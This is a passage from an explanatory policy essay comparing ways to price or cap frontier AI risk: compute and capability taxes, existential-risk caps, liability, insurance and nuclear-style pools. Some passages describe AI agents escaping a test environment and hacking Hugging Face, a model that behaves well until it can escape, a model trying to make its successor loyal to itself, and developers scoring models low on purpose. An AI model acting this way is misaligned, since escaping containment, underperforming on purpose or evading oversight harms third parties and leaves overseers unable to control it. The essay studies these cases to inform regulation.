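The clause's alternative, a limit on inputs, would let CAISI go back to limiting compute. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* combines limits on compute with measures of capability. Companies would have to use a minimum share of their compute to serve customers, perhaps 70%, and another share for safety research whose results they publish, perhaps 25%. The government would track capabilities with something like the ECI and adjust those shares if progress were too fast. A flawed index would do less damage under this scheme because no company's tax bill would depend on it directly, though companies could still try to lower their scores.

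The same proposal includes a rule that needs no scale. It would let companies use AI in their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier.

None of these schemes is close to working. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one yet knows what pacing means or how to implement it. Testing also takes people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the testing requirement in an earlier federal framework would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every major release.

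### Measuring before training ends

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a tax on measured capability comes after the developer has spent the money to build it. The delay is worse for a cap, because by the time a test shows that a model is over the limit, someone could already steal it.

Forecasts can solve most of the money problem. A developer could predict the score from the planned compute and the results of smaller models, pay a provisional tax, and settle the difference after testing. At $1 million per ECI point above 120, a developer that forecast a score of 145 would pay $25 million in advance, then another $5 million if the model scored 150.

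A cap needs more accurate forecasts than the rough ones published so far. Ho and colleagues extended their trend three years ahead, to October 2028, and got a time horizon of 17 weeks for the best models, with a 95% range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. A developer predicting its own next model looks less far ahead and knows much more about the model, so its errors should be smaller. But a forecast five ECI points too low would still understate the time horizon by about half.

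Tests during training can catch some of these errors. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, and they or an auditor could test each copy and stop the run as it neared the limit. Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey favoured checks before release (1.46) and at regular intervals, such as whenever training compute had grown by a set amount (1.41). They supported checks before training much less (0.46).

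Testing a half-trained copy can still give misleading results, because an ability may appear suddenly between two tests and the copy has not had its later refinement. Testers would have to refine each copy before testing it, or set the stopping point well below the cap. They would also need to know how much compute each copy had used, so even a cap on capability would probably rely on measuring training compute to schedule tests.

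## The case for estimated risk

A capability test usually measures what a model can do for someone who has already got past its safeguards. The danger also depends on how many people get past them. Supporters of estimated risk want a tax or cap to reflect both, so that a developer can pay less tax or stay under the cap by making a model safer without making it less useful.

### Two equally capable models

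Suppose two developers each train a model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and both models score 150 on the ECI. Either model could help criminals break into companies' networks. The lax developer adds a few weak safeguards, and 90% of the criminals who want the model's help get it. The careful developer trains its model to refuse such requests, monitors conversations and closes suspicious accounts, so only 10% get help. An assessor estimates that the lax developer's model will add $54 million a year to the victims' losses and that the careful developer's will add $6 million.

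| Tax | Lax developer | Careful developer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 per 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, paid once | $50 million | $50 million |
| $1 million per ECI point above 120, paid once | $30 million | $30 million |
| Estimated harm, paid yearly | $54 million | $6 million |

The careful developer's safeguards save it $48 million a year under the risk tax and nothing under the other two, although it has to pay for the safeguards in all three cases.

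A capability tax can reward some safety work. If a developer removes virology papers from its training data, the model may do worse on a test of bioweapons knowledge, and a tax based on the score would fall. But monitoring users and protecting the weights from theft do not change the model, so of the three bases, only estimated risk accounts for them.

### Building an estimate

A risk estimate, like a capability threshold, starts with a threat model. The figures above are based on a scenario in which 100 criminal gangs each try five ransomware attacks a year, locking a company's data and demanding payment. A successful attack costs the victim $2 million. To succeed, a gang must complete three steps, and the probability given for each step is the chance that it works if the earlier ones did.

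| Step | Without the model | With its full help |
|---|---|---|
| Break into the network | 25% | 40% |
| Gain control of it | 40% | 50% |
| Lock the data | 40% | 50% |
| All three | 4% | 10% |

Without the model, 4% of the 500 attempts succeed and cost $40 million in total. If every gang had the model's full help, 10% would succeed and cost $100 million, so the model would add $60 million. The lax developer lets through 90% of that added cost, or $54 million, and the careful developer lets through 10%, or $6 million.

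The probabilities are multiplied together, so errors in them compound. If the assessor had set each of the three probabilities in the last column a fifth higher, the model's full help would have added $133 million instead of $60 million.

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, have tried to make such estimates for real attacks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) studied a single step of an attack, in which a criminal group creates malware and installs it at a large company. They showed cybersecurity experts five hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human teams had solved them in times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest puzzle its AI model could solve.

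The experts started from professional forecasters' estimate of a 25% chance of success without AI. They put the chance at 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. The more capable model would therefore add between 15 and 40 percentage points, and a tax based on the high end would be nearly three times as large as one based on the low end. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded two experts' answers because those two had misread what they were asked.

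SaferAI's later paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models whole attacks in nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to states spying on one another. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of completing every step, and the damage if they succeed. The researchers first estimated these numbers for a world without useful AI, mostly from records of past attacks. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine experts then estimated how each number would change as AI got better at Cybench and a second benchmark. The experts gave best guesses and ranges, then revised them after discussion.

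A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for each number from that expert's range, and calculated the yearly loss. Repeating this many times gave a spread of possible losses. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of late 2025 raised the expected loss.

Asking experts about all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts. On the scenario that humans had also assessed, the human and simulated estimates were roughly the same for probabilities but not for quantities such as the number of attackers. The humans' estimate of the added risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated one. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet, and that advice would apply to a tax bill.

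Neither study estimates how well safeguards work. Both assume that attackers already have full use of the model, so they would give the lax and careful developers the same score. Testers could fill part of this gap by paying people to try to get past the safeguards and counting how many succeed. But the criminals the careful developer turns away might use another company's model. If an equally capable model is free to download, the careful developer's safeguards prevent much less harm than $54 million a year, and the developer's fair tax depends on what its competitors do.

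### Risk limits in other industries

Some industries already have legal or recommended limits on estimated risk. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation guideline under which failures that prevent a safe landing should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight-hour. In Britain, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if its yearly risk of killing a member of the public is above one in 10,000, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

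Koessler and colleagues recommend using such a limit for AI mainly to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a government will tolerate $10 million a year in added ransomware losses. The model in the example would add $60 million without safeguards, so its safeguards must stop at least five-sixths of the gangs. The government could then require safeguards of that strength for any model with that level of hacking ability. Developers would have to pass tests of ability and safeguards, and nobody would need a new risk estimate for each model.

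They would not let risk estimates settle such decisions, mainly because the estimates are too unreliable. AI also has so many uses that assessors will miss some routes to harm. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable in return for AI's benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how cautious to be under uncertainty. They would give risk estimates a larger role if the estimates improved.

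A corrective tax avoids part of the last problem. Officials would still have to put a price on deaths, but they would not have to set an acceptable level of risk, because the developer pays for whatever risk remains. However, a tax needs more accurate estimates than a limit does. If a model might add either $20 million or $200 million in losses, it breaks a $10 million limit in both cases, but the tax on it could be wrong by a factor of ten.

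To set a tax based on risk, officials could estimate the harm for each combination of capability and safeguards, publish a table of charges, and test each model to find its place in the table. Developers could then see in advance how much tax better safeguards would save them.

### Revenue times misalignment

The simplest proposed formula comes from Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*. They suggest a tax of

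*T* = *RM*

where *R* is the revenue from an AI system and *M* is its misalignment, from 0 for a system that acts entirely as humanity wants to 1 for one that is completely at odds with it. A system with $10 billion in revenue and a misalignment of 0.05 would owe $500 million. Reducing its misalignment to 0.02 would save the company $300 million. At *M* = 1 the tax takes all the revenue.

Measuring *M* would require knowing what humanity wants. Konya and colleagues propose asking a representative sample of people from every country which futures they prefer, and using AI to predict their views on questions they did not answer. Another model would predict the effects of the system's actions, and comparing those effects with people's preferences would give *M*.

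Konya and colleagues use revenue as a proxy for the size of a system's impact, which is a serious weakness. A developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights for free may have no revenue to tax, and a model that a company uses only in its own research brings in none. The formula also treats a chatbot that often gives unwelcome advice much like one that rarely does anything wrong but might help start a pandemic. They suggest that the tax could rise faster as misalignment grows. They also limit the proposal to AI short of superintelligence, since the harm from a misaligned superintelligence might be unlimited.

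### A monthly limit on existential risk

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed limiting the risk itself after a period of simpler rules. The simplest of its four options is a pause on improving models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. The government could then switch to the minimum compute shares or the nine-month rule for AI research. The last option is a cap on each company's estimated existential risk, which the AI Futures Project thinks is probably the best system but hard to run well.

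Several outside assessors would have the same access to a company as its employees. Each would estimate the risk from the company's operations over a coming period, and the government would compare a weighted average of the estimates with the cap. As an illustration, the proposal assumes that racing at full speed would bring a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could lower this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, a 40% total risk works out to roughly 1% per company per month.

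A risk of 1% a month compounds to 1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup>, or about 11% a year. If three companies each stayed at the limit and their risks were independent, the total risk would be about 30% after a year and 40% after 17 months. The AI Futures Project admits that a limit of 1% a month is enormously high compared with the aviation limit of one in a billion per hour. Spread evenly over a month, 1% is about 14 in a million per hour, or 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the accident might be human extinction.

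A risk cap's advantage over a compute limit is clearest when something goes wrong. Suppose a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself. A compute limit would only slow the company down, but a risk cap would give it a reason to withdraw the model until it had fixed the problem. The cap would also give the company a reason to choose a training method that was ten times less efficient but safer.

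But the cap would not reward all safety work. Research that might make models safer in two years would not lower this month's estimate. And, as with any limit, a company already at 0.5% would gain nothing by lowering its estimated risk to 0.1%.

The outcome would depend heavily on how the government combined the assessors' views. If one assessor puts a company's monthly risk at 0.3% and another at 3%, the simple average is 1.65% and the company is over the cap. Giving the more worried assessor a weight of one-fifth lowers the average to 0.84%, which is under the cap, so the company may carry on. The AI Futures Project also warns that a government could use such judgements to punish a company it disliked, since nobody could prove that an assessor was biased. Compute limits would be harder to abuse in this way.

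### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed a limit that would depend on a judge's decision. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block only models that could cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) adds that the danger must be imminent.

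Independent evaluators would assess the developers and their models, and would report any such danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of an assessment. The department would then have to convince a federal judge.

The policy framework on which Anthropic based the draft would still use compute as a filter. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the framework covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by developers that have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

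The draft's reported limits specify the size of the harm but not a numerical probability. Suppose one model is almost certain to cause $900 million in damage and another has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion. The government could not block the first under the damage limit, although its expected damage is about 18 times as high. It might block the second if a judge accepted that a 1% chance was an imminent danger. A tax on expected harm would apply to both models and charge more for the first.

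Most of the criticism was about who decides. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves, and quotes a legal researcher who predicts they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The judge would not have to defer to the evaluators or the department, but would have to consider how blocking a model would hurt its developer, its users and the public. The draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model available. The bill would also override some state AI laws without letting the department set its own safety standards.

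Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, wants the government to be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with advanced AI would be permanent. In a reply reproduced in the article, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, argues that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He agrees that it is probably time to reconsider the limits, which came from California law. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft.

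The dispute over who must prove their case in court matters more than the exact limits, because risk estimates are so uncertain. If experts put the chance of a disaster anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the side with the burden of proof will usually lose, whether it is a department trying to prove a model dangerous or a developer trying to prove it safe.

### Deposit insurance premiums

American banks already pay a charge based on estimated risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, repays insured depositors when a bank fails, and banks fund it through premiums. Until 1993 they all paid the same rate per dollar of deposits. A bank that made reckless loans paid no more than a cautious bank of the same size, just as the lax and careful developers owe the same compute tax. After a wave of failures in the 1980s, Congress told the FDIC to charge riskier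 banks more.

The base is now roughly a bank's assets minus its own capital. The rate depends on how likely the bank is to fail and, for large banks, how much a failure might cost. Under the schedule that took effect in 2023, rates run from 2.5 to 42 cents a year per $100 of the base. For most smaller banks, the FDIC uses a statistical model of which banks fail within three years to combine examiners' ratings with figures such as the share of loans in arrears. A bank can cut its premium by holding more capital or making safer loans.

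That model depends on a long record of losses. About 1,600 American banks failed or needed the FDIC's help between 1980 and 1994, and almost 500 failed between 2008 and 2013. The FDIC knows the cost of the failures and has the accounts that these banks filed beforehand, along with those of thousands of banks that survived. Cyberattacks may eventually provide a similar record for some of the harm from AI. A premium for catastrophic risk would have to rely on expert judgements like those SaferAI collected.

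## The case for letting insurers and courts set the price

Some lawyers and economists would leave the pricing of AI risk largely to courts and insurance companies. The government would make developers liable for the harm their models cause and require them to insure against it, but officials would not have to work out a rate. The reasoning is that a private insurer, unlike FDIC officials setting a risky bank's premium, loses its own money if it charges too little, and it can lose the customer to a competitor if it charges too much.

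### From damages to a premium

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Suppose the victims of the ransomware gangs could recover the added losses from the developers. The lax developer would then expect to pay $54 million a year in damages, and the careful developer $6 million. An insurer that took over these payments would have to charge at least that much on average. If it added a fifth for its costs and profit, the premiums would be $64.8 million and $7.2 million, so the careful developer's safeguards would save it $57.6 million a year.

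The premium works like a tax on estimated risk, except that a company calculates it and most of the money goes to victims. The developer pays before any harm occurs and can ask how much a better safeguard would lower the premium. Competition also makes bad estimates unprofitable. An insurer that ignored the safeguards and charged both developers $36 million would soon lose the careful one to a competitor and be left with the lax one, whose claims cost $54 million.

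This depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, the usual rule for accidents, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A court might find the careful developer's safeguards reasonable and award the victims nothing, even though the model still adds $6 million a year to their losses. The developer would have no reason to improve further.

Strict liability is much closer to a corrective tax, because it makes whoever caused the harm pay for it, however careful they were. American law applies it to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He wants courts to treat the development of the most advanced AI the same way.

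Under either rule, the price reflects only the harm that victims can prove. If a gang locks a company's data, the company may never learn which model the gang used, or whether it used one. If only a third of the losses led to successful claims, expected damages would fall to $18 million and $2 million, and premiums would fall too. Harm should be easier to prove when a model acts on its own, because the developer may have records of what it did.

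### Firms that cannot pay

Suppose a firm worth $50 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the firm cannot pay more than it has, so it expects to pay only 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion. A safeguard that cost $2 billion and halved the risk would spare the public $5 billion in expected harm, but the firm would not buy it because it would save only $0.25 billion in expected payments.

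In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) used a mathematical model of accidents to show that judgment-proof parties, those that cannot pay in full what a court says they owe, take too little care under strict liability. The gap between the expected harm and what a firm expects to pay widens as the possible damage grows. If a firm that can pay at most $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the firm expects to pay only $0.5 billion. A firm can also widen the gap on purpose by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets.

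The firm would not choose to insure against the full loss either, because a fair premium would be $10 billion, twenty times what it expects to lose without insurance. That is the main argument for making cover compulsory. If the law required a policy of $100 billion, the premium would be about $1 billion before the insurer's costs. The firm's own $50 billion would still be at stake, so it would face $1.5 billion of the expected harm instead of $0.5 billion, and the other $8.5 billion would remain unpriced.

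Compulsory insurance can also backfire. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that it tends to improve incentives to take care if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but otherwise tends to weaken them. If a firm's premium doesn't depend on how careful it is, insurance leaves it with less to lose from an accident, because the insurer pays. Shavell adds that such requirements may keep firms with few assets out of activities that would have been worth the risk.

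Weil would reduce that last problem by scaling the required cover with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by Weil in February. A startup with a harmless model might then need very little cover. But someone would have to test the models, and developers would have the same reason to score badly as under a capability tax.

### Punitive damages for near misses

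In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes a more ambitious answer to the judgment-proof problem, collecting the missing money early from accidents small enough for a firm to pay for. Weil's premise is that most of the expected harm from AI lies in "uninsurable risks", catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. Sometimes a smaller accident reveals such a risk. For example, an AI agent might escape from a test environment and damage another company's servers before anyone stopped it. The victim would receive ordinary compensation, and the court would add punitive damages to reflect the catastrophe that the same flaw could have caused.

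The extra sum for each near miss would be roughly

*D* = *U* / *N*

where *U* is the expected harm that nobody would otherwise pay for and *N* is the expected number of near misses. In the earlier example *U* is $9.5 billion. If such a model has a 20% chance of causing one near miss, *D* is $47.5 billion, which the $50 billion firm can just about pay. Its expected bill rises from $0.5 billion to about $10 billion, the full expected harm.

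But if the chance of a near miss is only 10%, *D* is $95 billion, and the firm is judgment proof again. With these numbers, the method works only if there are at least 19 near misses for every catastrophe. It fails completely for a danger that gives no warning, such as a model that behaves well until it can escape for good.

Developers could also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. Suppose a $100 million filter would stop half the near misses but not make the catastrophe any less likely, while a $3 billion safer training method would halve the chance of both. The filter would save the firm $4.75 billion in expected punitive damages. The training method would then save only about $2.6 billion more, which is less than it costs. So the firm would buy only the filter, even though the training method would spare the public $5 billion in expected harm.

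Weil accepts that this is a potential problem and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. In the example, the filter is the cheapest way to prevent many of the near misses but does nothing about the catastrophe, so the court would award little or nothing in punitive damages for those near misses. The firm would no longer earn billions by hiding the danger, but it would also lose the reason those near misses gave it to adopt the safer method.

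The test would also be hard for a jury to apply, because jurors would have to decide how some precaution would have changed the odds of a catastrophe that did not happen. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that courts and juries would have to estimate these correlations, and that suitable smaller harms may be hard to find. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If the near miss did $10 million in damage, an award of $47.5 billion would be 4,750 times the compensation.

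The proposal still has some value. Even a much smaller award would give developers some reason to investigate near misses, and a court would have a real accident to study, whereas an official setting a tax before release would not.

### Lawsuits and bills in 2026

A near miss of this kind has already reached court, though not in the form Weil proposes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The direct harm was therefore modest, but the same behaviour would be much more worrying in a more capable system.

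California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which the company lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

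The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted each misleading statement, or each person misled, the total could be far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices. Those two remedies could cost OpenAI much more than the penalties, but none of the three depends on how much harm a worse escape might have done.

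OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California's lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That argument would be irrelevant under strict liability, but it would carry some weight under a negligence rule, since courts often compare a defendant's precautions with those of similar firms.

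The Trump administration also favours liability, but mostly as an alternative to new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that those laws might not be strong enough. Few precedents establish how careful a developer must be, or how to divide liability between the developer and the customer who gave the model its instructions, so insurers cannot easily price the risk.

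The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a regime that Hashim and colleagues call ambitious. Hugging Face seems to be the sort of victim the rule is meant to protect. A company that suffers a ransomware attack might not be covered, because a model that helps a gang is doing what its user intended. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the bill would also impose civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections. But unless developers also had to carry insurance or hold enough assets, they would still be unable to pay the damages from the worst accidents.

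Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) first reported the bill in October. Several senators from both parties want to go further and add criminal liability for AI makers and users, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

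The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute, is the closest of these proposals to Weil's view of the law. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Its bill would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, on the ground that developing them is ultra-hazardous. It would also void contracts that make others cover a developer's liability. Without that clause, a developer could shift its liability to customers who have no control over how it trains its models.

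Europe has moved the other way, with the European Commission withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation after the recent incidents with AI agents. One open question in Europe is who pays when a model causes harm during testing, before it is sold.

Like Weil, the researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung want clearer liability, but they would rely on it less heavily. They think it should mostly fill gaps until the government has proper regulations. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core problem, the risk that developers impose on others.

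### Insurers as regulators

Insurance supporters hope that insurers will reduce risk as well as charge for it. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can sometimes do this better than a government agency, because they have more information and pay for their mistakes. An insurer sees claims from many customers and learns which precautions work. It can inspect a customer, offer a discount for a safeguard, or refuse to cover a firm that will not install one. It can also pay for research. American fire insurers helped establish Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, and car insurers fund crash tests.

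Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, are much more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). An insurer has a financial reason to prevent only the losses its policies cover, and it can often protect itself more cheaply by raising the premium, lowering the limit or excluding the risk than by making the customer safer. Inspections cost money, and if an insurer does discover a better precaution, its competitors can copy it for free.

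Cyber insurance offers some support to both sides. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* cites work by the sociologist Shauhin Talesh on how cyber insurers act as regulators in practice by turning disputed risks into conditions for cover. But for years many insurers relied on questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. They became much stricter after ransomware losses rose around 2020, which suggests that insurers can regulate once they have learned from claims what to ask for.

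Nobody wants to wait for AI catastrophes to produce the claims insurers would use to set prices. But there are only a few leading developers, and each would pay a large premium, so an insurer could afford to send its own experts to study each one. Developers may soon have more to show those experts. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

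A badly written mandate could fail by letting a developer pay premiums to its own insurance subsidiary, known as a captive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends barring pure captives and encouraging a specialised insurer, or a mutual that the developers own together. In a mutual, each developer would lose money from the others' accidents and so would want them to be careful. The mandate would focus on catastrophes and leave everyday losses to the ordinary market.

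### What insurers will cover

Insurers are currently mostly trying to avoid AI risk. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) worries that this retreat will hold back the use of AI and proposes ways for the government to help the insurance market develop.

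Unlike a high premium, an exclusion for AI losses gives developers no way to save money on insurance by becoming safer. Careful and lax developers pay the same amount, and neither is covered for those losses.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) sorts AI risks into those insurers expressly cover, those they exclude, and "silent" exposures, where a policy does not mention AI but may cover it by accident. An insurer cannot charge for a risk it has not noticed, so silent cover compensates victims but does not reduce the risk.

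Specialist policies exist, but they are small or narrow. In 2025 the firm Armilla launched one through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs much worse than expected, which might help a bank whose chatbot starts giving wrong answers. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss.

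Better data alone may not lead insurers to offer much more coverage, because catastrophes violate several of the conditions for ordinary insurance. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* condenses these conditions from a 1982 list by the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner. Among other things, losses must happen by chance, the insurer must be able to assess them, and the largest possible loss must be bounded.

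With no record of past catastrophes, insurers may disagree widely about the odds. Suppose three insurers estimate the chance of a claim on a $10 billion policy at 0.1%, 1% and 3%. Their fair premiums would be $10 million, $100 million and $300 million. The developer will buy from the cheapest insurer, the one most likely to have underestimated the risk. Economists call this the winner's curse. Competition corrects such errors when insurers see claims regularly, but here it could favor the insurer that is most wrong, and the error could go undiscovered for decades.

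Insurers also rely on most of their customers not having a loss in the same year. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $100 million a year, and its payments will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years. Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance per year of failing for all of them at once. The expected payment is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $10 billion in a year when the model fails. If it doesn't have enough money to cover those claims, the insurer is itself judgment proof.

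Human extinction would leave no one to make a claim, so covering it would cost an insurer nothing. Competition should push the premium for that cover toward zero, however likely extinction was. Even if the insurer could estimate the risk perfectly, the developer would learn nothing about the harm from the premium.

### The nuclear precedent

Governments faced a milder version of this problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst accidents at nuclear power plants. The United States responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now provides coverage in layers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes these as about $500 million of ordinary insurance, then about $13 billion from the nuclear industry collectively, then the government.

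The industry's share comes from retrospective premiums, which plant owners pay only if an accident at any plant uses up the ordinary insurance. An inflation adjustment in 2023 raised the maximum for one accident to about $158 million per reactor, payable over several years. With around 95 reactors, the pool is now about $15 billion. If an accident caused $2 billion in damage, the plant's insurers would pay $500 million and the owners would owe about $16 million per reactor for the rest.

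The owner of a safe reactor owes the same retrospective premium as the owner of a dangerous one, so the premium is not a risk tax. But it gives each owner a reason to care about the safety of everyone else's reactors. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American owners set up their own organisation to inspect plants and share lessons, though they had other reasons too, such as the fear that another accident would end the industry.

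The owners' liability ends when the pool runs out. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the Act caps it at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but not to pay any particular sum. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion. An American accident of that size would leave most of the cost to taxpayers or victims. The Act therefore solves only part of the judgment-proof problem, because the cap legally frees owners from paying for damage beyond the pool.

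Some European countries use a similar structure under the Paris Convention. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) puts the minimum layers at €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from member states jointly, or €1.5 billion in all. It warns that an AI version could lead to disputes about what counts as an "AI incident". It may be much harder for an insurer to tell whether a model caused a bank failure than whether a reactor released radiation.

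Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced AI models should be strictly liable for catastrophic accidents and for events that could easily have become catastrophes. Only the developer would be liable, so victims would not have to sue every company that had used or adapted the model, and insurers would know whose conduct to examine. Liability would be limited, as in the nuclear industry, and insurance would be compulsory. Trout expects insurers to study the causes of accidents, monitor developers and lobby for stricter safety rules, but does not consider this a substitute for regulation.

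The main difficulty in copying the nuclear pool is that there are few AI developers. If five developers each owed up to $10 billion after an accident, the pool would hold at most $50 billion, or 5% of a $1 trillion loss. A disaster might also destroy confidence in the whole AI industry and wipe out much of the wealth the developers would need to pay their shares.

### The state as last insurer

A government can borrow and tax on a scale that no insurer can match, so it could cover losses above what private insurers cover, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes for AI. Private insurers would be less likely to withdraw suddenly if their own losses were limited, and the government could demand better security, more transparency or a fee in return.

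Developers may already have some of this protection for free. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses "charity hazard", where people take fewer precautions because they expect the government to rescue them. For AI, this requires a disaster large enough to force an emergency response and an industry the government considers too important to let fail. The evidence from other industries is mixed. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010, the companies responsible relied on government emergency services, but the government got its money back. A government that depended on an AI developer for its economy or defence might find it harder to insist on repayment.

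If a rescue is likely anyway, charging for it in advance is better than providing it for free. But the fee has to depend on the risk, or it will have the same fault as the FDIC's old flat rate. Suppose private insurance covers the first $100 billion of a $1 trillion loss and the government covers the other $900 billion. The fair fee is $9 billion if the chance of the loss is 1%, but only $0.9 billion if it is 0.1%. The government covers this layer because private insurers will not, so there is no market price to copy.

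Trout would get the estimate by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, and scoring their answers in a way that rewards honesty even when nobody can check the answers against events. The fees would help fund safety research. Trout argues that this scheme would cause less litigation than Weil's punitive damages and make it clearer to developers which risks to reduce. It might do so if the experts explained their estimates and the fee fell when a developer addressed their concerns.

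The government, unlike a private insurer, could charge for the risk of extinction, because the fee is meant to change what developers do now and does not depend on anyone making a claim later. Such a fee would be a tax on estimated risk, and officials would have to defend the estimate in public.

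## The case for choosing a target and adjusting the price until it is met

A government that cannot defend an estimate of the harm can still set a charge. It can decide how much of the activity it will accept, charge for each unit, and raise the charge until companies cut back to that level. This is called target-based pricing, and Baumol and Oates (1971) proposed it for air and water pollution in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*. Officials would choose a physical target, such as a limit on the sulphur dioxide in a city's air, and look for the price that achieves it.

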